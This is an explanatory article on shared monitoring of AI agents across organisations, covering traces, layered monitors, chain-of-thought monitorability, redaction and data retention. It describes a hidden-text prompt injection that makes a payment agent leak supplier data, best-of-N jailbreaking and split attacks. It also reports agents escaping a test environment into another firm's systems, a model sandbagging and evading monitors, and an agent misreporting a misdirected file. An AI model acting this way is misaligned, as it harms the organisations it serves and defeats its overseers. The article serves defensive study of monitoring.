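# Shared monitoring of AI agents across organisations: keeping data separate and deciding what the monitor may see

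## What a shared monitoring service is and who takes part in it

A shared monitoring service watches the AI agents of many separate organisations and warns someone when an agent, or a person misusing one, seems to be doing harm. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as read files, query a database, send email or run code. IBM, which sells software for monitoring agents, describes their work as a loop. The agent looks at the current state of the task, plans a step, acts through a tool and checks the result. It repeats this until the task is complete or a person has to approve something.

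An organisation's agent fleet is all the agents it runs, often many at once and under several accounts. The organisation may not know how big its fleet is. Microsoft (2026) points out that employees install agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code on their own machines, and security staff cannot see many of these. The available counts come from companies with a commercial interest. VentureBeat (2026) reports a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that its sensors detect more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on customers' machines, in 160 million instances, but this figure covers AI applications of every kind, not just agents. In the same article, Cisco says that 85% of its surveyed enterprise customers had pilot agent programmes and 5% had moved agents into production.

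The organisations whose agents a service watches are called its tenants, a term from cloud computing, where many customers share one provider's machines. Whoever runs the service is the operator. The monitor is the software, usually including a language model, that reads records of the agents' work and raises alerts, which are reports that something needs attention. Each record, called a trace, contains the agent's instructions, inputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output.

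### A trace, step by step

Suppose a maker of machine parts has an agent that handles supplier payments. One morning's trace might look like this (the case is invented, on the model of an attack that Microsoft describes, in which a web page with hidden instructions turns an email agent against its owner):

1. **Instruction.** A clerk asks the agent to check the week's invoices and queue the payments.
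2. **Tool call and result.** The agent searches the accounts mailbox and finds 14 invoices. One includes a link to "new payment details".
3. **Tool call and result.** The agent opens the link. The page shows a bank account number and also contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to email the full supplier list to an outside address "for verification".
4. **Reasoning.** "Supplier has changed banks. Verification needs the supplier list. Send it, then update the account."
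5. **Tool calls and results.** The agent sends the list and changes the account number in the ledger. Both calls return "success".
6. **Output.** The agent reports to the clerk that all 14 payments are in the queue.

Nothing here failed technically, so traditional monitoring tools, which track errors and response times, would have shown no problem that morning. In Microsoft's version, the health metrics likewise stay normal while sensitive documents leave the company. Only a reader who compares steps 3, 4 and 5 can tell what happened. But that reader also sees the supplier list, the bank details and the contents of 14 invoices, and most of the difficulty in sharing a monitor comes from this access.

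### From cheap screening to a person

Human reviewers could not read every trace. Codenotary, whose product AgentMon watches agents at many companies, claims to monitor more than three million agent interactions a day and to flag about 7% of them. Techzine puts that at about 210,000 flags a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take roughly 2,200 people working eight-hour days. Monitors therefore work in layers, running checks that need little compute on everything and more intensive checks on what is left.

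OpenAI outlined its own version on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the bottom layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity while it works. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. It also sends on a random 5% of what the probes pass, as a check on what they miss. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events, running code in an isolated environment if it needs to. For sensitive internal work a further stage compares the trace with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, and decides whether to call a person. (OpenAI's most sensitive internal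 traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model.)

The best evidence that this works comes from a replay and a live case. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran the recorded behaviour through the strengthened monitor, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but the monitor's designers already knew about the incident. The live case, from September, is better evidence, though it is only one case. The monitor took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had found a way onto the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

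In the version OpenAI runs for customers, on select external deployments, flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's own reviewers, so the person who reviews them usually works for the tenant. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the alert that person first receives has little detail: a category of concern, identifiers for finding the affected work in the tenant's own records, and a field showing whether the system registered a block. A flag means only that the agent's actions need review. The monitor also works alongside the agent and does not hold up each action for approval, so a stop may come late and does not undo what the agent has already done. In the invoice case, the supplier list could be gone before anyone heard about it.

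### Who runs the service

**The model developer** has the closest view of the model. When a tenant connects directly to the developer, every prompt, every tool result that the tenant's software sends back and all of the model's reasoning pass through the developer's servers. With a closed model, only a party that runs the model can attach probes to its internal activity. The developer sees little of what happens inside the tenant's own systems. For example, it learns of a changed ledger entry only if the change appears in a tool result. It also doesn't see agents that run on a competitor's model.

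OpenAI's misalignment monitor is a working example. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that, for its Astra models, the monitor can pause or end conversations in ChatGPT, in the coding agent Codex and in the programming interface (API) through which companies build their own agents. This monitoring protects the tenant from its own agent. Developers also monitor to protect the public, and themselves, from the tenant. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, and cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. Both kinds of monitoring may read the same traffic, but a tenant will welcome the protection from its agent and has reason to be wary of monitoring aimed at itself.

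A developer has a commercial interest in keeping customers who object to being watched. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company began keeping data for 30 days with its model Fable 5 because serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, but many customers in regulated industries found those terms hard to accept. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and OpenAI's counterpart is Private Safety Processing. Both aim to let automated systems find patterns over time while the customer keeps control of the records. A company that reports on the mistakes of a product it sells also has a clear conflict of interest.

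**The cloud company** takes part when a tenant rents the model through a host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. The host then has the traffic, and the developer may have none of it. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS to keep all traffic for up to 30 days and its staff to review whatever a classifier flags. Customers eligible for Anthropic's new safeguards are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It does not share what it keeps with the developers. Microsoft likewise does not let OpenAI or other customers see a customer's prompts, but its own employees may read samples that its abuse monitoring has flagged.

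Besides this policing, cloud companies sell monitoring as a product. Microsoft's product, Agent 365, has been on general sale since 1 May 2026 at USD 15 per user a month. It draws on what Microsoft already has from running its customers' logins, devices and office software, and a preview feature lists agents that the customer runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that by September, Microsoft's security software was also recording risky behaviour and blocked actions by supported agents from other makers. Each addition gives customers another reason to stay with Microsoft.

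**The independent vendor** has no model of its own to defend and can cover agents from several developers at once. What it can see depends on where it connects. CrowdStrike works from the endpoint, meaning the laptop or server on which software runs, and promises a live inventory of "the entire agent fleet". CrowdStrike's *AIDR* calls the endpoint the only vantage point for observing and acting on agents in real time, though the company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells endpoint sensors. IBM's Guardium product, in private preview for this use, instead takes in records of users, projects, files and conversations through an interface that Anthropic provides. It then matches them with tool logs and database logs by user, time and session to make a single timeline. In the invoice case, Guardium could link the clerk's request to the altered ledger entry, which the developer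 might never see, but only as long as Anthropic kept the interface open.

Vendors profit from alarm, so their figures should be read with some care. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters recorded agent-triggered "detection leads" at 2.5 times the rate of human-triggered ones in the first quarter of 2026. A lead is something to look into, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. Codenotary's 7% doesn't either, because it includes runaway token use and abnormal retries along with exposed passwords and attempted attacks, and most of its anomalies arose inside legitimate work.

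The tenants of an **outside evaluator** are the AI laboratories themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine its internal monitoring, with access to code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased model versions, training data and the monitoring systems, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

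These groups inspect the laboratories' monitors, but the agreements do not make them operators of a permanent one. They already face the operator's problem of needing access to confidential information from competing companies. Anthropic, too, has planned an independent review with METR, covering incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, so one small organisation may learn the inner workings of two direct competitors. AI companies worry that evaluators could pass proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators need enough access to reach a finding and enough freedom to publish it, since their judgement is of little use if the public cannot see it.

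### Why organisations share a monitor

Expertise is the reason customers give most readily. Large companies have long monitored their own employees for insider wrongdoing, and Anthropic found that they now want help extending this to agents. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) lists the basic questions that security chiefs bring to the company: how to keep track of the agents, what they are doing, whether they have the right access, and whether they can leak data. A firm still asking these questions is unlikely to build its own layered monitor.

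Cost also favours a shared service, though less than list prices suggest. Agent 365 for 500 licensed people costs USD 90,000 a year, while keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people. But the licence buys software, and someone at the firm still has to read the alerts. The larger saving is in filtering events. CrowdStrike claims to process around seven trillion events a day, from which its hunters examine more than 14 million leads daily. ASIS International puts the result at about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. These are CrowdStrike's own figures and cover all its threat hunting, including but not limited to agents, but few companies could afford to do this much filtering themselves.

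A shared monitor can spot attacks that span several firms, which is the one advantage no firm can build alone, whatever it spends. Suppose that the page with the white text also reaches the payment agents of three other manufacturers. Each firm would see only one odd change of bank details, but an operator with all four as tenants would see a campaign and could warn a fifth firm before its agent opens the link. OpenAI and Anthropic both make similar arguments. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes attackers who coordinate across accounts, and Anthropic says that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. These arguments support monitoring across accounts, but a monitor shared by several organisations is needed only when an attacker's accounts are spread over more than one tenant.

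### Four ways it can go wrong

**The operator sees too much.** Traces can contain privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and strict rules often govern who may read them. Scott DePasquale leads a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks, and eight of its members worked with Anthropic on the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, he says their questions included who holds the data and the keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

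**One tenant's data reaches another.** This is a cross-tenant leak. A storage fault could show one manufacturer another's invoices. A leak can also happen without a fault, when the warning to the fifth manufacturer contains enough detail to reveal which of its competitors the attackers have hit.

**The monitor sees too little to be useful.** OpenAI's misalignment monitor does not cover requests through Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces. The monitor's alerts may also arrive without a stated reason for customers with zero data retention, under which a provider promises not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's earlier safety checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately, so they were poorly suited to catching an attack spread over many interactions. Measures that stop an operator from seeing too much tend to make this problem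 worse.

**Someone breaks into the service.** AgentMon reports finding passwords and access tokens in agents' interactions. An operator that stores traces centrally holds these for every tenant, so one break-in could expose them all. An intruder who could also alter the monitor could switch off every tenant's alerts.

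## What a monitor needs to see of an agent's work

An operator can collect anything from a count of an agent's tool calls to its full trace, including its reasoning. Each addition lets the operator detect more kinds of harm but exposes more of the tenant's secrets. Another invented case shows this trade-off. A law firm represents Ms Harlow in a dispute with her former business partner. A paralegal tells the firm's agent to send the Harlow file to Jo Marsh, Ms Harlow's new accountant. The firm's address book lists two people called J. Marsh, and the agent picks the one who works for the other side's lawyers.

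### One email at five levels of detail

Counts and timings alone show when and how often the agent called the model and its tools, and how much text went through. They can reveal an agent stuck in a loop, a fleet that is suddenly busy at three in the morning, or 400 emails where the firm expected one. They can't distinguish the email to the wrong Marsh from any other email. They also reveal a little confidential information. If the merger team's agents work through three nights in a row, for example, a merger is probably close. Such data can also be hard to separate from content. Under OpenAI's guide to API data, approved customers can keep "customer content" out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs, but the guide counts classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content. A classifier's verdict that a prompt concerns malware, for instance, still reveals something about the prompt.

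If the monitor also sees tool names and destinations, it can tell that the agent searched the contacts, opened a file and sent an email to a particular address. A simple rule can now catch data going to a domain the firm has never dealt with, or an agent using a tool it should not use. This might have been enough if the wrong Marsh had been a stranger with a webmail account, but the firm writes to the other side's lawyers every week, so the address raises no suspicion. Tool names and destinations could also let an outsider work out who the firm's clients are and who they are in dispute with, and in some matters even the fact that someone has hired a lawyer is confidential.

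Tool arguments are what the agent passed to each tool, and results are what the tool returned. The monitor now has the email's text, the attachment and the search result listing two Marshes, so it can detect that a file about Ms Harlow is going to someone who acts against her. It can also catch a command that deletes a database, a password pasted into a web form, or the white-text instruction in the invoice case. It still can't tell for certain whether the Harlow email is improper, because courts often require lawyers to hand documents to the other side, and an email doing that would look much the same. The monitor also now sees the privileged file itself, so for a law firm this step up in access exposes more than any other.

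With full prompts and outputs, the monitor can tell that the agent sent the file to the wrong person. The paralegal wrote "her new accountant", and the recipient is not an accountant. The agent's final message, "File sent to Ms Harlow's accountant", is false and gives the paralegal no reason to check. Prompts also reveal misuse by people, such as an employee who asks the agent to gather client lists the week before leaving. But the monitor also sees the lawyers' instructions and strategy, and the standing instructions that the firm wrote for its agent and may not want a competitor to copy.

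The agent's reason for doing this is still hidden. Before they act or answer, reasoning models write out text that researchers call the chain of thought. For the Harlow email it might read "Two entries for Marsh, use the most recent one". In that case the agent made a mistake, and the firm should tidy its address book. If it reads "This Marsh is on the other side, but asking would delay the task", the agent knowingly broke confidentiality, and the firm should take it out of service. If it mentions a note inside the file telling the agent to copy in this address, somebody planted the note and the firm is under attack. The email is the same in all three cases. Reasoning can also reveal things about the client, because it can contain guesses that nobody at the firm wrote down, for example that Ms Harlow seems to be hiding an asset.

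Even the complete trace contains only what the agent saw. If someone had typed the wrong address into the accountant's contact entry, everything in the trace would look right, and the firm would learn of the mistake when the accountant called about the missing file.

### How much the reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures the value of reading an agent's reasoning. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, and tests it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations change the task, for instance by planting a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the agent's behaviour. Others use mathematics problems with only a few routes to the answer and test whether the monitor can identify the route the model took. A third group covers outcomes that researchers can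 measure directly, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it clears, which is the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. They also improved faster when given more computing power. The one marked exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests, so the advantage in a real law firm could be larger or smaller.

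*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same gap in looped models, where monitors that saw only actions did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more work without writing anything down. In several examples from one small model, when loops were added, the final answer became shorter and no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had led to it, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation and the reasoning still contained the link. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations and do not treat them as evidence of deliberate concealment.

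The reasoning will not always contain the evidence, though. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two conditions under which it should: the model cannot carry out the harmful action without reasoning, and the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read. Sabotaging a large program probably meets the first condition, but picking the wrong name from a list of two does not, since a model can do it with hardly any thought. The paper also separates monitorability from whether the reasoning matches the final action. A model could plan a safe reply and then produce a harmful one, which a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss.

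In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its reasoning monitors had become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol at most output lengths. Full context means the monitor had the whole record, so the gap remained even with full access. Forkast puts Astra's score for controlling its own reasoning at 60.9%, against 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI's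 earlier article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of this ability as reassuring.

There are reasons not to overreact. Most of the evasion results come from tests in which people told the model to evade. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Sending an email to the wrong person is such a task. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security limits better than Sol, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, if the system that raises the flags reads the reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

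The trend may continue at other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to OpenAI's use of a looped design in Astra mainly because competitors might copy it and push it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard. This trend would probably be bad for tenants, because an operator that can learn less from the reasoning will want to see more of everything else, which at the law firm means the client's file.

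### Redaction

Redaction software is meant to find personal data and credentials in the trace and replace them before the monitor reads it. Fixed patterns can find a card number or a well-known type of access key, but finding names and addresses requires a model that takes the surrounding words into account.

One such model is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April for anyone to download. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates whether each one is harmless or belongs to one of eight sensitive categories: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It also estimates whether a sensitive token begins, continues or ends a sensitive stretch, or is the whole of it, which makes 33 possible labels per token. The software then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels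 for the passage, which makes it less likely to cut a name in half. A sentence giving Ben Morgan's address becomes "private_person lives at private_address".

Two numbers describe how well this works. Recall is the share of sensitive text that the filter finds, and precision is the share of what it masks that was really sensitive. OpenAI's own measurements vary a great deal with the material:

| Test | Recall | Precision |
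|---|---|---|
| General personal data, with corrected test labels | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Credentials in program code, with corrected test labels | 96.5% | 75.0% |
| Legal questions and medical consultations | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same after training on 10% of that dataset's training examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Credentials straight after a phrase saying what they are | 70.8% | 98.7% |
| Credentials with no such phrase | 36.1% | 100% |

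If the Harlow file contains 1,000 tokens of personal data, the filter would leave about 19 of them readable at the best rate in the table and 205 at the rate for legal and medical text. The legal and medical test slightly understates the filter's performance, because it includes unusual account numbers and its labels cover only the person asking the question, so masking anyone else's name counts as an error. Still, a law firm should test a filter on its own documents before relying on it. The drop for credentials without an introductory phrase also matters for agents, because a tool result is often a string with no surrounding text to identify it.

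Whether the operator receives the unredacted record first depends on where the filter runs. Privacy Filter is small enough for a laptop, and OpenAI points out that text can therefore be masked without leaving the user's machine. An independent vendor might then never receive Ms Harlow's name. If the vendor filters the record on arrival, it has already held the whole thing, and the tenant has to trust it to discard the original. The model developer is in a different position again, because its model has to read the real file to do the work. Redaction can limit what the developer stores or shows to reviewers, but the text has already passed through its servers. (The firm could mask names before the model sees them and restore them afterwards, but this fails when the task depends on the names.)

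Redaction can also hide what the monitor is looking for. In the Harlow case, a filter replaces both Marshes' addresses with "private_email", so the monitor can't tell the right recipient from the wrong one. OpenAI warns in its model card that in legal and similar work, excess redaction can remove context that reviewers need.

Redacting credentials is worse, because the credential itself is often the evidence. Suppose one of the firm's agents opens a document that contains the password to the court filing system, and an hour later an agent on a different account logs in with that password. A monitor that can read both traces can match the passwords, which is good reason to suspect theft. If both have been replaced with the word "secret", the monitor can't tell that they match. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to detect stolen and leaked credentials, among other things, so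 a tenant that masks every credential before the monitor reads the trace could lose part of the protection it signed up for.

Replacing each value with a consistent code instead of a general label partly fixes this. The tenant's software can run every password or address through a keyed hash, a function that always turns the same input into the same code. Nobody can check guesses against the codes without the key. The monitor could then detect that one password appeared on two accounts, or that the email went to an address other than the accountant's, without the codes revealing the password or the addresses. But this works only if the filter marks exactly the same characters each time, because one extra character produces a completely different code. Privacy Filter often finds part of a credential but gets its start or end wrong. On the program-code test, its combined score for precision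 and recall (F1) falls from 0.844 to 0.624 when OpenAI counts only exact matches.

### The developer's secrets

Model developers, like tenants, have information they want to keep private. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival that could collect the raw reasoning could train its own model on it. Withholding this text can also limit which models researchers study. For its 2025 monitorability tests, OpenAI compared its own models with outside models that give access to their full reasoning. The Anthropic model it used was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic had released several newer models by then.

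There is a reasonable safety argument for hiding a model's chain of thought from customers. Under OpenAI's approach, training does not penalise the model for what it writes there. If every customer could read the chain of thought, the developer would come under pressure to make it polite and presentable, and a model trained that way might learn to leave out evidence of misbehaviour.

Independent monitors are at a disadvantage because they may not see an agent's reasoning. A vendor with software on the law firm's machines can see the email leave and the mail server accept it, while the developer can see the agent's reasoning: "This Marsh is on the other side, but asking would delay the task". Unless they share what they can see, neither can establish both what happened and why. A summary of the reasoning helps only if it includes the sentence about Marsh, and the vendor cannot check whether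 it does.

Asking an agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. OpenAI tried follow-up questions, such as whether the model had done anything "sketchy". Monitors got more information from the model's reasoning about the question than from its reply alone, which OpenAI attributes to models not being forthcoming with users. A vendor without access to raw reasoning gets only the reply.

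Developers do share some records. OpenAI's Compliance Platform lets business customers connect logs and metadata from their ChatGPT workspace to outside security tools. OpenAI has also published datasets and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results. But an outsider still needs a closed model's raw reasoning to run the most informative version of those tests on it. For now, a tenant that wants a monitor to see the reasoning usually has to let the developer run that monitor, which creates a conflict of interest.

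### A test for legitimate access

More visibility usually improves detection, so an operator can't use detection alone to decide how much a monitor should see. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), is a better starting point. She argues that privacy means information flows in the ways people expect from the setting in which they shared it, rather than secrecy or personal control over information. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves, such as in confidence or under a court order. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow a violation of privacy.

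Ms Harlow's file can properly go from her lawyers to her accountant. Sending it to the other side changes the recipient and is a serious breach. Sending it to a monitoring service changes the recipient too, and calling the service a safety measure does not by itself make that acceptable. Legal practice does have room for some outsiders, such as a copying firm or an IT contractor, provided they keep the material confidential and use it only for the job. A monitor can claim a similar place if it accepts similar terms, and four questions bring those terms out:

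1. What is the stated purpose? "Safety" is too vague to rule anything out. "Finding client files sent to people who should not have them" is specific enough for the firm to object when the operator does something else.
2. Is this level of detail necessary? The operator can find out by replaying known incidents with one kind of data removed. If the monitor catches just as many without the attachments, it should not receive attachments. It can also start with destinations and open the file only when something looks wrong.
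3. Who or what reads it? Software that discards a harmless trace exposes Ms Harlow less than a person who remembers it, and a reviewer at her own law firm is a smaller change than one at a technology company.
4. What follows from the reading? A private warning to the firm is easy to justify. Using the same trace to discipline the paralegal, suspend the firm's account or improve the operator's product needs its own justification.

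(A flow can pass all four and still be unlawful, or go wrong later because the operator keeps the record too long.)

Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems do fairly well on the third question. Anthropic says that automated systems analyse the traffic and that flags go to the customer without needing review by Anthropic employees. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. The systems' purposes are narrower than a tenant might assume. Anthropic lists serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, along with stolen credentials. A misdirected client file isn't among its examples, so the law firm shouldn't count on an alert. OpenAI's purposes include catching agents that exceed their authority, but its alerts have heavier consequences, since OpenAI can use them to decide on enforcement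 against the customer. Both systems are weakest on necessity. The companies explain why they must connect interactions over time, which is a reason to keep records together but doesn't establish that the monitor needs every part of every trace.

The most serious objection to Nissenbaum's approach is that it relies on existing norms, and shared monitoring of AI agents is too new to have any. The answer therefore depends on what the monitor is compared to. It may read a legal file if it is like a copying firm, but not if it is like a stranger who sits in on every meeting between lawyer and client. Existing norms can also be bad. Many companies already watch their employees closely, and a theory that starts from established practice could justify extending that surveillance to agents simply because people are used to it.

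Nissenbaum replies that existing norms get only the benefit of the doubt, and that a new flow of information can displace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Legal confidentiality exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers, so whether they would hold back if they knew about the monitor is a better question than whether the monitor resembles a copying firm. A survey of clients could partly answer it. The difficulty remains, though, because the firm, the operator and the client may rank the purposes differently. Ms Harlow might well prefer a monitor that reads her file and detects where it has gone to one that leaves it unread. But the firm and the operator agree the terms, and she has no say unless the firm asks her.

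## Where the records are kept and who holds the keys

A monitor that checks each request without keeping a record can catch requests that are clearly harmful on their own. It misses harm that is visible only when several requests are viewed together, and Anthropic and OpenAI give this as their main reason for keeping records.

Rewording is the simplest example. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a filter with no memory of earlier attempts stops 99% of them, and that the attempts are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% for a single attempt and about 95% for 300.

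An attack can also be split into requests that each look harmless. Suppose a thief copies the access key that the law firm's agents use to reach the model. On Monday he asks for a script that lists the machines on an office network, on Wednesday for help reading an old database format, and on Friday for a tool that uploads files overnight in small batches. Any IT department might ask for these, but from an account that has only ever summarised contracts, they look like preparation for a theft. Real operations can be much larger. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes one that Anthropic documented in September 2026. It targeted roughly 50 organisations, and an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

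These attacks call for different records. To detect rewording, an operator could keep a running count of each account's blocked requests and delete the text. The thief's count would stay at zero because the filter never blocks him. Linking his requests requires the text or a detailed summary of it, so split attacks and stolen credentials are the main reasons to keep prompts and responses.

It is less clear how long the text must be kept. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in August that anomalies are "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour", as The Stack reported. That is a better argument for keeping records for a few days than for a month. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that 30 days is right. A patient attacker can always wait longer than the retention period, so extending it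 slows attacks but doesn't rule them out. To justify 30 days, Anthropic would have to show how many attacks it would miss if it kept records for only a week.

### Screen and discard

Under zero data retention, the developer's classifiers check each request as it passes. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic promises only that it does not store prompts or responses "at rest", which in practice means on disk, once it has returned the response. Since there is no stored text, nobody has to decide who holds its key. Some by-products do remain for a while, such as the template for a structured answer, which can stay in a cache for up to 24 hours after its last use.

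The exceptions affect agents more often than chatbots because many of the features agents use depend on storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date. Claude Managed Agents keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the agents itself. Anthropic does not block these features for customers with zero retention, and it treats using one as a choice to step outside the agreement. A single developer at the law firm could therefore switch on code execution and leave client material on Anthropic's servers for up to a month without anyone else at the firm knowing.

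Anthropic may also keep a session for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. This would not apply to the thief's requests, since none of them was flagged. By Friday Anthropic has deleted his requests from Monday and Wednesday, so it can no longer connect them.

### The developer keeps the records

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement as standard for its Mythos-class models. These are now Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, and the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of each. The new rule requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. It changed nothing for older models or for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

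When a customer connects directly, the records are stored on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says its staff cannot read them by default. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or modify. After 30 days the software deletes everything except flagged material and whatever the law requires Anthropic to keep. Anthropic encrypts the records with its own key unless an eligible customer supplies one.

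Anthropic lets an organisation limit the rule to part of its work by turning retention on for one workspace, a separate area within its account, and leaving it off in the others. The law firm could then use Fable for its own bookkeeping and an older model for client files. Any request to use Fable from a workspace without retention fails with an error.

In the stolen-key case, all three of the thief's requests would still be stored on Friday, so the monitor might be able to link them. Anthropic would also hold a month of data that the firm's own lawyers had sent through that workspace.

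### Why customers resisted

In a report that Bloomberg's Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy, and that it could hurt the business if competitors did not follow.

The customers who spoke to Anthropic mostly accepted the security argument. But Anthropic reports that letting another company store their data would have required them to notify all their own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive material. Many also had rules that barred a reviewer at a technology company from seeing confidential documents. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes too far in saying that storing the data would violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows personal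 data to be stored under certain conditions.

Companies that rented the models through Amazon had a separate complaint. At launch, AWS required them to select a setting that let Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models, keep their data and share it with the model's developer. The analysts at Securosis picked out AWS's own warning that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". For them this destroyed the point of Bedrock, which had been a neutral broker between customers and developers. The change was also easy to miss. InfoQ (2026) reported that security tools set up to watch Bedrock would not notice someone turning retention on, because AWS logged the event under a different source. AWS recommended putting Fable in a project of its own, and one security specialist published a policy that blocks retention across a whole organisation except in approved accounts. (On 12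 June, three days after the rule took effect, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable later returned.)

By November AWS had dropped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, records of Fable traffic now stay with Amazon, and the old sharing setting no longer triggers any sharing. Anthropic's staff therefore can't read the records, but Amazon's staff still may, and Amazon's pages differ on how much. The page on abuse detection limits potential human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while the one on data retention allows AWS to review the data "on any request". A customer that cares about this should get the narrower wording into its contract. It should also check where the records are stored, because if Bedrock sends a request to another region for processing, the record stays in that region.

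Competition probably made Anthropic move faster. On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing and presented it as a way to keep offering zero retention. The next day Douglas said Anthropic had been working with more than 100 customers on something similar, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

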